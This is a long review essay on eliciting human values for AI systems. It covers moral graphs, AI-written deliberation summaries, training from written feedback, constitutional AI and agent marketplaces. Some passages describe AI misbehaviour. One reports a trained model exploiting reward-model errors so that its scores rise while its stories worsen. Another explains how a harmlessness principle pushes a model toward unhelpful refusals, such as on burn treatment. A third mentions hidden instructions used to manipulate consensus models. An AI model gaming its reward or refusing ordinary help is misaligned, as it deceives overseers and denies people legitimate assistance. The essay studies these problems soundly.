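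The cards are more specific than a word like "honesty." One card related to honesty is about the strength of the evidence for a claim, while another is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. People who all say they value honesty could therefore produce different cards.

GPT-4 next writes stories about imaginary people who used to act on one value and now act on another. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser. The researchers consider one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because it clarifies what really mattered or because it balances that with something else. If most participants say the person became wiser, an arrow labeled with the context connects the two values. These arrows form the moral graph.

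PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages by their links, then finds the leading values for each context. If people judge value A wiser than B and D wiser than A, D gets credit from both judgments, even from people who never compared D with B.

### What 500 Americans produced

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and together produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of contradictory judgments. Eighty-nine percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations for comparison, and participants rated those lower on every question about legitimacy that the researchers considered relevant. Some of the difference may come from having an attentive interviewer instead of a list of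 statements to vote on.

The researchers also report that the method brought out expertise. Among women who said they had considered or had an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy." As more people's judgments came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result concerns only one value, which about 13 people had expressed.

The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results. The obvious check would be to show some participants a story in which the person moves from the supposedly wiser value to the other one, and see whether they also approve. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with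 human values*, a forum post about the study, similarly asked whether the researchers had measured what happens when they vary the process.

The method also can't resolve every conflict. If the city can afford only one of the late bus and the new school route, the parents and the evening riders may fully respect each other's values and still disagree about which to fund. The researchers accept that some disputes are about who wins and who loses, and suggest settling those another way, such as by a vote.

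### Do summaries leave people out?

Every method that uses a model to write statements depends on how faithfully the model represents what people wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this by having five language models summarize 3,000 opinions on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary on measures that included how well it represented that opinion.

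The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to judge summaries, because general-purpose language models agreed poorly with people. The trained judge did better, but its correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48. They used it to compare 18 language models. The summaries improved as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, but adding more, up to 300, didn't improve them further.

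To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways:

| Who counts as a minority | Gap in representation, tariffs | Gap in representation, AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose text was unusual, according to software | 0.03 | 0.04 |

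The gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. On the five-point scale people used, the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point and the others are between about 0.2 and 0.3. When the researchers compared randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, the gap almost disappeared, so group size doesn't explain it.

This is fairly good evidence that summaries represent unusual opinions less well, but the trained judge could account for part of the gap. If it has trouble recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary, it will score the summary low even when the opinion is there. Having the people who hold those opinions rate the summaries would settle this.

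The groups identified by the two definitions also overlap by less than 10 percent. One person with an unusual opinion used AI for help with brewing kombucha, which a policy summary could fairly leave out. Another, who felt alone and unsupported, used AI to talk about PTSD without being judged. Leaving that out could be more serious, although many others also mentioned AI as a source of support. A summary therefore needs to consider how much is at stake for someone as well as how rare their opinion is.

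*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of opinions also affects summaries, but the study found no meaningful effect of order.

### Do models add opinions of their own?

A summary can also contain views that nobody expressed, and readers may not notice if those views sound plausible. One comparison by Boehmer and colleagues shows that a made-up slate of opinions can look representative. GPT-4o wrote a slate about an obesity drug without seeing any reviews, and it scored 3.15, compared with 2.75 for a slate GPT-4o wrote after reading all 80 reviews. Reading the opinions did help in the other three tests, and GPT-4o was also the judge.

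Small changes in meaning are harder to detect than invented opinions. Lazar and Manuali describe a 2023 attempt to use language models to summarize public comments to a US government agency, in which the models often made subtle but significant changes to what people had said. If a resident wrote "later buses, if fares don't rise," a summary that listed them as supporting later buses would stay close to their words but omit their condition, so they could be counted in favor of a plan that raises fares.

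Organizations could guard against this by linking every claim in a summary to the comments behind it and asking a random sample of commenters whether the summary represents them. Fish and colleagues suggest a stronger check for important decisions. Participants would vote on each other's original statements alongside the model's slate, and the organizers would reject the slate if a large enough group had been denied a statement it was entitled to. In the bus example, four residents who all preferred one neighbor's wording could block the slate if it broke the rule. This would catch many of the model's mistakes, but it wouldn't reveal that a good compromise was missing if neither the model nor any participant had written it.

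### The democratic objection

Even a faithful summary of people's statements may not meet democratic standards. Lazar and Manuali judge these methods by six things democratic procedures are supposed to provide: equal standing, control over those in power, participation in public life, a way for losers to accept defeat, a chance to change one's mind through contact with others, and better decisions. They conclude that language models could support public debate but should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions.

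They object least to summarizing, since a government that can process every comment is more responsive than one that can't. But they want higher standards for models than for civil servants, because nobody can hold a model accountable and the same bias could affect every consultation that uses it. Human summarizers are biased too, but different people's biases may partly cancel out.

They are more skeptical about having models write compromises. They argue that people in an open debate will usually propose enough options, and that conflicting interests are what prevent agreement. The participants in these trials had little to lose, and might have been less accommodating if the result had affected their taxes. Fish and colleagues offer a good counterexample, the 2016 Brexit referendum, which gave voters no option between staying in the European Union and a clean break. A drafting system could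 have suggested intermediate options, but politicians would still have decided whether to put them on the ballot.

People who don't get their way also need a reason to accept the result. With an ordinary vote, anyone can check the count. Lazar and Manuali argue that nobody can inspect how a language model reaches a consensus statement, and that people would try to manipulate it with hidden instructions if the stakes were high. Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that this opacity can undermine legitimacy. They propose building fairness into the voting rule, which anyone can examine and designers could change to give minorities more weight. They also propose monitoring the models with tools that help explain their behavior.

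That answers part of the objection. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice both use explicit rules to choose among statements, so a language model doesn't make the whole decision. But it does produce the drafts and predictions that the rules use, and counting predicted votes fairly doesn't correct wrong predictions. The problem is much smaller when the participants themselves vote on the final statements.

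Lazar and Manuali object most strongly to models that stand in for voters. Using an old survey to predict Dana's vote treats her preferences as fixed and gives her no chance to hear from an evening rider or a driver and reconsider. It also removes her from public life, even if the prediction is accurate. The Habermas Machine avoids some of these problems because its participants respond to statements that include other people's views, and they often change their minds. Fish and colleagues did not include such a stage when they tested generative social choice.

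The alternatives also have drawbacks. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on how to allocate kidney transplants in the United States that took 20 years, though it led to a rule that doctors and patient groups widely praised. A model could reasonably help with such a process by summarizing submissions and drafting proposals, as long as people could check its work and made the decision themselves. Using its predictions in place of their votes would need a much stronger justification than any of these trials provides.

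Who sets up the process matters too. OpenAI helped fund both generative social choice and Moral Graph Elicitation through a program on public input into AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the program's ten projects and found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions. The paper encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

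Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. Even a slate that represented every participant perfectly could therefore leave out many of the people who most distrust the system that wrote it.

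## Training AI models on what people write

A list of statements that everyone accepts doesn't change how a chatbot behaves until somebody trains the chatbot on it. Standard RLHF learns from comparisons and can't use such a list directly, so a developer has to convert the statements into a form a learning algorithm can use, such as an example to imitate or a score to raise. The text might be a comment on one answer, a principle for all answers, or a description of one person, and the conversion usually loses some of its content.

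### Revising an answer from a comment

The simplest method is to have a model revise its answer in response to a comment, then train it to give the revised answer straight away. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a paid annotator picked the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. A GPT-3 model wrote five revisions of the faulty summary and judged which followed the comment best. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

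Evaluators then ranked new summaries against ones that people had written:

| Source of the summary | Beat the human summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the original summaries | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a comparison-trained reward model picking the best of 64 | 50.8% |

Used alone, comparisons were more useful than comments. Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the original model worked better than training on revisions, although the original model had to write all 64 for each summary used. Using both comments and comparisons gave the best results, which suggests that the model learned different things from each.

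Much of what the annotators wrote never reached the training data. The chosen revisions addressed the main point of the comment only 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for revisions by a model that hadn't seen the comment. Current models follow comments far better than GPT-3 did, but the quality of the comments also matters. In an earlier trial, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the trained model matched human summaries after learning from only 100 comments. The researchers wrote those comments themselves and often specified what the new summary should include. With 100 comments from paid annotators, the 2023 version did worse than the original model.

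### Comments instead of grades

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares comments with grades more directly. A small model attempts a task, a much larger model criticizes the attempt, and the small model tries again. Training then makes the second answer more likely as a first response, by an amount that depends on how much higher it scored than the average first attempt. If first attempts average 0.2 and the revision scores 1, the difference is 0.8. If revisions were compared with each other instead, the model would learn nothing once they were all correct, because the difference would be zero.

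A second version trains the small model to predict the criticism as well. Both did better than training on grades alone:

| Task | Grades only | Learning from revisions | Also predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Competition math | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Story writing (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

A model learns very little from grades when it nearly always fails. A model that solves one puzzle in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts to get one success, but a comment on any failed attempt can point out the mistake. When the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the model learned much less from its revisions.

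Puzzles and math problems have right answers, so these gains are about ability more than preference. Story writing is closer to helping a person who wants something particular, but a language model wrote the comments there too. Criticism from a stronger model clearly helps a weaker one, but criticism from a hurried human annotator might help less.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes how to train a model with less of an expert's time. An expert can't read the 100,000 or so stories that a model might write during training, so Ye and Benton train a reward model to imitate the expert's written assessments, then train the story-writing model to score well with it. As the story-writing model changes, it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while the stories get worse. The expert then assesses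 some of the new stories, and the reward model learns from those assessments.

With this method, the writer improved about 80 percent as much as it would have if the expert had graded everything, with up to 20 times fewer assessments. When the reward model learned only the expert's scores, it failed much sooner, and the writer began exploiting it within 200 training steps in every round. Comments without scores worked as well as comments with scores.

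This is the best evidence here that comments contain useful information missing from scores, because the same expert supplied both. But the expert was Claude Opus 4.1, which can write a detailed assessment of every story, and human reviewers might not. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice. Condensing the expert's comments into a general grading guide worked less well, recovering at most 35 percent of the possible improvement. A developer who reduces thousands of comments to a page of rules might lose a similar share of their value.

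### Complaints in ordinary conversations

Chatbot users write many comments without being asked when they complain about an answer or request a change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on these messages. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a needless explanation. The user points out that they asked for only one word.

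The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been:

score of a word = log (probability after seeing the complaint / probability before)

If the probability of the explanation's first word falls from 0.5 to 0.05, that word's score is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Words that become more probable get a positive score. Training on one complaint can therefore make the explanation less likely and the "yes" more likely, whereas a thumbs-down would apply to the whole answer.

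The training used about 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a general test of answer quality and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on following instructions. A smaller model gained more on the answer-quality test, rising from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent on hard math and coding questions. The gains were mostly modest, but they required no annotators.

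Users can also be wrong, and training on a complaint like the PRISM participant's about vaccine "propaganda" could make a model less likely to make correct statements. The tests measured general quality, so they don't show whether the people who complained would have liked the new answers better. The researchers did test adaptation to individuals, but with simulated users.

### Turning criticism back into a number

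A reward model can also learn from written criticism. Some newer reward models write an assessment of two answers before choosing one, but developers usually train them only on whether the choice matches a person's. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for 26 percent of its correct choices. In one example, a model chose an account of the French Revolution for its structure, while the human annotator chose it because the other account contained errors.

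Wang and colleagues give the reward model a bonus if its explanation resembles what the annotator wrote. Another language model extracts the main points from both texts and measures their overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the reward model's points that match with the share of the annotator's points that the reward model covers. Suppose the annotator made two points and the reward model makes three, one of which matches. The two shares are one-third and one-half, so F1 is 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the reward model gets no bonus. If two of its three points match, F1 is 0.8 and it gets the full bonus.

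Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.) The researchers then used the reward model to train a chatbot. AI judges preferred its answers to those of a chatbot trained without human criticism 52 percent of the time, preferred the other chatbot's answers 39 percent of the time, and called the rest ties.

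So the annotators' words helped, even though training reduced each criticism to a single yes or no. An annotator might write that an answer was accurate but would frighten someone who had just received a diagnosis. The reward model would learn whether it had mentioned the same point, but the training signal wouldn't distinguish a minor annoyance from a serious harm. The F1 measure was also checked on only 49 hand-labeled examples, where the version used in training was right 86 percent of the time.

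Most preference datasets contain no written criticism. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to reconstruct the missing reasons. They had GPT-4o suggest the reason for each choice in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different AI models. The model produced 4,469 different preferences, which the researchers grouped into broader categories. Clarity appeared in 48 percent of the comparisons, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent.

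Just 21 categories covered more than 89 percent of the preferences on the list. But the researchers had dropped any category that appeared in less than 1 percent of the comparisons (about 183), so the result can't show how much the rare reasons matter. Fifty people who looked at some of the comparisons picked the model's suggested reason more than 70 percent of the time. Like the model, they were guessing why a stranger had made a choice, so their agreement shows only that the reasons were plausible. Asking the original raters to write a sentence explaining their choice at the time would have been more reliable, though the PRISM data showed that people don't always know what influenced them.

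### Judging answers against written principles

Instead of collecting comments on every answer, a developer can write general principles and have a model apply them. Anthropic introduced this approach, called constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to the principles, then learns from the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues note that this is the same as their procedure, except that a model writes the comments. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, as *PrefPO* (2026) describes. These comparisons train a reward model in the usual way.

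People write the principles in words, but in the second stage the trained model learns them only through comparisons between answers. The reasons behind a principle, and any indication of its importance, have an effect only if they change which answer wins. In Anthropic's original version, the judging model applied one principle at a time, drawn at random from the list. Suppose one principle favors the shorter answer and another favors the answer that presents every side. On a question about immigration, the judge might choose answer A under the first principle and answer B under the second. If the two are drawn equally often, each answer wins half the time and the reward model gives them equal scores, as if the choice didn't matter, even though each principle clearly favored one answer.

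Drawing principles at random also gives more weight to anything the list repeats. If three principles concern politeness and one concerns accuracy, the judge will apply a politeness principle three times as often. Somebody therefore has to decide which statements are duplicates, and that decision changes how the model behaves. Showing the judge all the principles at once would let it weigh them against each other, but the result would then depend on the judge's own priorities. Training on the moral graph would settle some conflicts, because the graph attaches each value to the contexts it suits.

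### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested whether members of the public could write the principles (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them on Polis what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

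Polis sorted voters into two groups, which agreed on most statements but disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with enough support in both groups, and combined similar ideas. They then reworded the remaining statements as instructions for constitutional AI, which uses them to choose between two answers. For example, a statement that an AI should be helpful would become an instruction to choose the more helpful answer.

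About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched ones in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objective, balanced information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behavior to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described bad behavior to avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on language and math tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, such as age, disability and religion. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

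The experiment shows that a developer can train a useful model on principles from the public without an obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because the tests measured qualities such as bias and math ability, which are poor measures of how well the model followed the participants' principles. Showing the participants unlabeled answers from both models would have been a more direct check.

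Rewording the statements also changed their meaning. Someone who writes that an AI should never make racist remarks wants a prohibition, but a model told to choose the less racist of two answers will choose a racist one if the other is worse. If the principles are then listed without their vote totals, one that 95 percent of people supported looks the same as one that 70 percent supported.

Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic later conducted 81,000 interviews, reaching far more people than the experiment had, but the participants did not vote on rules.

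### Public input to the Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people in several parts of the world. The participants read requests on sensitive subjects, ranked several possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its existing written account of how its models should behave. It could then look for places where the participants disagreed with the document.

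They agreed more often than not. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them in the Model Spec. It postponed or rejected others, including proposals to allow more sexual content for adults and more political content tailored to particular groups.

If the rankings show that most people reject the answer the Model Spec favors, OpenAI knows there is a problem but not which sentence to change. People might dislike the rule itself, think it doesn't apply to that request, or just find the answer preachy. Their written explanations can help distinguish these cases. But people might have raised issues that none of the chosen requests brought up if they had read the rules directly.

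This kind of exercise probably has a more lasting effect than one round of training, because a sentence in the Model Spec can influence many later models. But revising the document doesn't guarantee that the models will change. To find out whether the survey made a practical difference, OpenAI could show the same participants answers from models trained before and after the revision.

### Scoring answers for one person

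Principles written for everybody can't settle matters of taste. If half of a model's users want brief answers and half want thorough ones, a standard reward model r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x, will score both kinds about equally. One remedy is to add a description of the person, c, to the reward model's input. The score becomes r(x, y, c), and the rest of the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same.

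Suppose someone asks how to fix a leaking tap. Answer A gives three steps, and answer B explains how taps work. For a person who has written "just tell me what to do," a reward model might score A at 2 and B at 0, which gives A an 88 percent chance of being preferred. For a person who likes to understand things before touching them, the scores might be reversed. The same model can serve both people, and perhaps a third whose description was not in its training data.

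The reward model here still needs comparisons to learn how descriptions relate to choices. If nobody in the training data mentions being dyslexic, the reward model has to rely on what its underlying language model has already learned about dyslexia. Descriptions can also be true but too general to help. In PRISM-X, even training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's.

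A description may also fail to identify what is wrong with a particular answer. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants concise help with a technical problem. One draft buries the solution in background, while another leaves out an essential step. "Be concise" applies to both, but they need opposite corrections. So during training, a language model reads each answer alongside a description of the intended style and writes what should change and what should stay. The method excludes answers that are already good enough.

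Shen and colleagues train a separate adapter, a small set of adjustments to the model, for each of four styles: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Another component reads the user's request and selects one or two of them. To combine two styles, the system adds their adapters and can subtract a fraction of the adapters for the opposite styles. At one setting, "warm and concise" would mean adding 0.75 each of the warm and concise adapters and subtracting 0.25 each of the impersonal and thorough ones. AI judges rated the resulting answers as a better fit for the intended preferences than those of a model that was just told which style to use.

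The requests came from PRISM, but the researchers ignored what each participant had written about their own wishes. They rewrote the requests to express preferences they had assigned, then judged the answers by those preferences, which may not have matched what the participants wanted. None of the four styles would always suit someone who had asked for "short answers, unless I'm upset".

### Rules from a conversation

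Another option is to store the person's preferences as text that the agent reads before it acts, without training the model further. CLIPR, the system from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* that produced the diet dialogue, turns a short conversation into a numbered list of rules. The user can read the list, and a different language model can use it.

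After writing the rules, CLIPR tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. It may ask another question only if its recent accuracy drops unusually far below its average, which in most of the tests meant 1.5 standard deviations. If the average were 85 percent and the standard deviation 4 points, CLIPR might ask once accuracy fell below 79 percent. It adopts a revised rule only if the new list of rules does at least as well as the old one on the decisions it has handled since the last revision.

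In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0 percent of kitchen tasks that resembled its examples. GATE, which keeps the whole conversation and writes no rules, was correct in 69.5 percent, and a system that learns from users' corrections in 61.4 percent. There were only 14 such tasks, so CLIPR's lead over GATE amounts to about two decisions per person. On 41 less familiar tasks, CLIPR scored 87.3 percent and GATE 85.3 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately.

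The check on new rules protects against confused or careless answers. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading feedback, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. But the check can also reject a correct revision. Suppose Dana's son joins the after-school club, and she tells the agent that jobs ending at six are now fine. Her new rule would mispredict many of her recent decisions, because she rejected those jobs at the time. The researchers assume that preferences stay stable while the system is in use, so CLIPR can't distinguish a change of circumstances from a mistake. Storing the date and reason for each rule would help it do so.

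### Letting people correct the model's guesses

*From Weights to Words* instead starts from people's choices and puts the model's conclusions into words. A language model generates possible reasons for the choices and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as a movie's emotional depth. The researchers then find out how each dimension corresponds to the preference model's internal numbers. When someone chooses *The Color Purple* over a parody, the system can therefore show them the conclusion it would draw, perhaps that they love emotional movies, and let them correct it.

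The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose movies. Everyone made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three conclusions and could keep or remove each one, while others could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love." The researchers then measured how much the corrections improved predictions of choices that the model hadn't learned from:

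| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | No improvement |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices. As it saw more, predictions with and without corrections became about equally good. Using the ten dimensions helped more than the corrections did, improving predictions by 7 to 8 points over ten random dimensions, even when participants never saw the dimensions.

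With movies, people preferred the summaries that took account of their keep-or-remove corrections, although those corrections hadn't improved the predictions. The near-unanimous approval of CLIPR's rules therefore may not mean that the rules predict choices well, since a person can recognize a description as their own even if it has little predictive value. The description could still be valuable to them in other ways, for example by letting them remove a conclusion they find insulting.

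These participants also couldn't add anything. They could reject the idea that they loved emotional movies, but they couldn't write that they avoid them only on weeknights. Although the descriptions are in plain language, participants correct them by choosing from fixed options. A text box would let people say more, but the interpreting model would then have to infer which numbers to change.

### Literal readings and the developer's choices

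A model can follow a principle closely and still defeat its purpose. If the principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the model will often choose a refusal, because a refusal gives no information and so can't do much harm. A person asking how to treat a burn would then get nothing useful. Adding a second principle that favors helpfulness reduces the problem, but the developer then has to decide how the model should resolve conflicts between the two. Explaining the purpose of each principle would also help, if the judging model takes the explanation into account.

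An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that attempts to elicit human values and encode them in AI systems will almost certainly fail. It describes democracy as a constantly changing pattern of behavior in which people adjust to what others accept or punish. Wearing a seatbelt, for instance, was once optional and is now required by law. The essay proposes that AI agents learn to notice disapproval, work out which action caused it, and behave differently next time.

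That is a good argument against treating any constitution as finished, but it doesn't show that written principles are useless. An agent that learned only from disapproval could absorb a majority's prejudices as well as its social norms, and a written rule against discrimination would be one defense against that. Written law also has an important role in the essay, because as societies grow more varied, people need a recognized body to settle ambiguous cases. They can rely on that body only if it is stable, clear and neutral.

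For a commercial AI model, the developer usually does that job. In the public exercises, the companies and their partners chose whom to invite, which statements or requests to show them, how much agreement to require, how to word the results, and which proposals to adopt. Some of this discretion is unavoidable, and some is desirable, since a majority might vote for a rule that harms a minority or breaks the law. But a developer could also use it to accept the suggestions that don't inconvenience it and postpone the rest.

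Publishing the original statements, the votes and the reasons for each rejection lets outsiders look for that pattern, but it doesn't show how much the rewording matters. To measure that, a developer could give the same statements and votes to two independent teams, have each write a set of principles, and train a model on each set. If the models gave noticeably different answers, the difference would come from the teams, not the public.

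## Agents that trade, vote and deliberate on written instructions

So far, Dana's agent has mostly dealt with people and companies that act for themselves. If nearly everyone had an agent, the agents would deal mainly with one another. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines them as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements. Evidence on how well this would work comes from simulations and a few small trials.

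### Bargaining with a neighbor

Suppose Dana's neighbor Marcus plays the drums at home on Saturday evenings. Playing there is worth $40 an evening to him, because that is what a studio would cost. Quiet is usually worth $25 to Dana, but this Saturday she has to study for an exam, so quiet is worth $60. If Marcus is entitled to play, Dana could pay him $50 to use a studio, and each of them would be $10 better off.

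Someone has to suggest this deal, settle the price and make sure Marcus stays away. Economists call this effort transaction costs. If these costs come to $30 in time and embarrassment, they exceed the $20 the neighbors would gain in total, so Marcus plays and Dana studies badly. If two agents could do the work for $1, the deal would go ahead. On an ordinary Saturday, drumming is worth more to Marcus than quiet is to Dana, so the agents would make no deal and he would play, whereas a ban on drumming would stop him then too.

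In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that agents could settle many conflicts this way. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbor could reach a private deal without regulation. Language matters because people attach conditions to their terms. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent finds that it must pay more to enter a street where a child has asthma, so it pays or takes another route. The residents' agents would waive the charge for a neighbor in labor who needed to reach the hospital.

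The law still has to decide who starts with which right. If Dana is entitled to quiet, she gets it free this Saturday, and on ordinary Saturdays Marcus has to pay her at least $25 to play. He plays on the same evenings either way. Krier concedes that this doesn't hold when money is short. If Dana has only $20 to spare, she can't buy quiet, but if she already had a right to it, she would refuse any offer under $60. Krier would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and would have governments or charities fund agents for people who can't afford them. Even with a free agent, Dana would still lack the $50 she needs to buy quiet.

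If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, any one of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that the homeowners privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn their answers into a single offer with the same payment for everyone. Homeowners could still sometimes gain by exaggerating, though Krier thinks honesty would be their best strategy. Suppose three homeowners would accept $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000. The common payment has to be at least $3,000, but the third homeowner could raise it to $4,000 by claiming to need that much, if the developer can afford the $12,000 total. Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but someone who sincerely couldn't bear the new building would pay the most.

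Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded. They expect agents to make searching, negotiating and contracting much cheaper, but they treat the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question. Much depends on how complicated the principal's preferences are. Selling a house is easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. Agents also have to learn when to defer. Marcus's agent might reasonably sell one quiet evening without asking him, but it should check before selling every Saturday until June.

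One of their more original ideas is a way to ask awkward questions safely. A job seeker may avoid asking about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions. If both sides committed their agents to routinely asking every legally permitted question, asking about leave would reveal nothing about the job seeker. Dana's agent could then ask about leaving at four without suggesting that she might want to.

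### When everyone has an agent

A job application used to take some effort, so sending one suggested that the applicant was interested. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could flood employers with tailored letters and make the right candidate harder to find. The Strange Loop Canon essay on agent markets reports a simulation of this problem in which customers look for contractors.

Each simulated customer had six weights, adding up to 1, that set how much each attribute of a contractor mattered. The value of a match was the weighted total of the contractor's attributes, minus the cost of searching. Suppose a customer with a historic staircase puts 0.7 on experience with old buildings and 0.3 on a low price. A specialist who scores 0.9 and 0.2 on these has a weighted total of 0.69, while a cheap generalist who scores 0.3 and 0.9 has a total of 0.48. A platform that had asked only about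 the budget would recommend the generalist.

Simulated customers either filled in a standard form or wrote freely, then either messaged contractors one after another or let the platform choose. When a language model interpreted the free text, matches were better in all cases, and letting the platform choose became more worthwhile. Most of the gain came from the model's ability to extract more from the text than a rule-based program could. Follow-up questions added little, whereas in the GATE study interviews often beat paragraphs that people wrote unaided. The simulated customers had definite weights to write about, so there may have been less for questions to uncover. Better prompts might also have made the questions more useful, according to the essay.

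The gains disappeared when every customer had an agent. Contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent. If contractors had answered the same number of requests as before, the share would have fallen only to about 10 percent, so they must have answered fewer in total. That drop depends on how the simulation models the burden of handling messages. Real contractors might also get agents to sort the requests, so the simulation shows that congestion can be severe, but the 88 percent figure isn't a reliable estimate of how severe it would be in practice.

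Introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare, as Hayek's argument would suggest. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors, a million pairs could exchange messages. If each participant only has to post or check a price, the work grows with the number of participants rather than the number of pairs. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research by Arnosti and colleagues, who found that limiting or redirecting applications can also restore the welfare that congestion destroys. A cap of ten applications a week would avoid the bias that prices create toward people with money.

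In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation, agents came close to the best possible outcomes only when search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, so replying quickly was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer. Charging for messages wouldn't fix this, but an agent could wait until a deadline and then compare all the offers.

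### Two meetings against an unlimited search

Even without congestion, searching more widely helps only if the agents represent people accurately. Liang (2025) proves in *Artificial Intelligence Clones* that when compatibility depends on enough attributes, meeting two people and choosing the better match beats searching through any number of AI stand-ins.

In the model, each person is a point with k coordinates, one for each attribute, such as punctuality or style of humor. The person searching is at the center of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is spread evenly through it. People closer to the center are better matches. Each AI clone is the real person's point plus a random error in every coordinate, and the platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

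In one dimension, the closest of m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away from the person searching. Even when two clones match perfectly, the people they represent are still some distance apart on average, because errors in the clones may have canceled out a real difference. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people in person gives a closer match on average than a platform that can compare unlimited clones.

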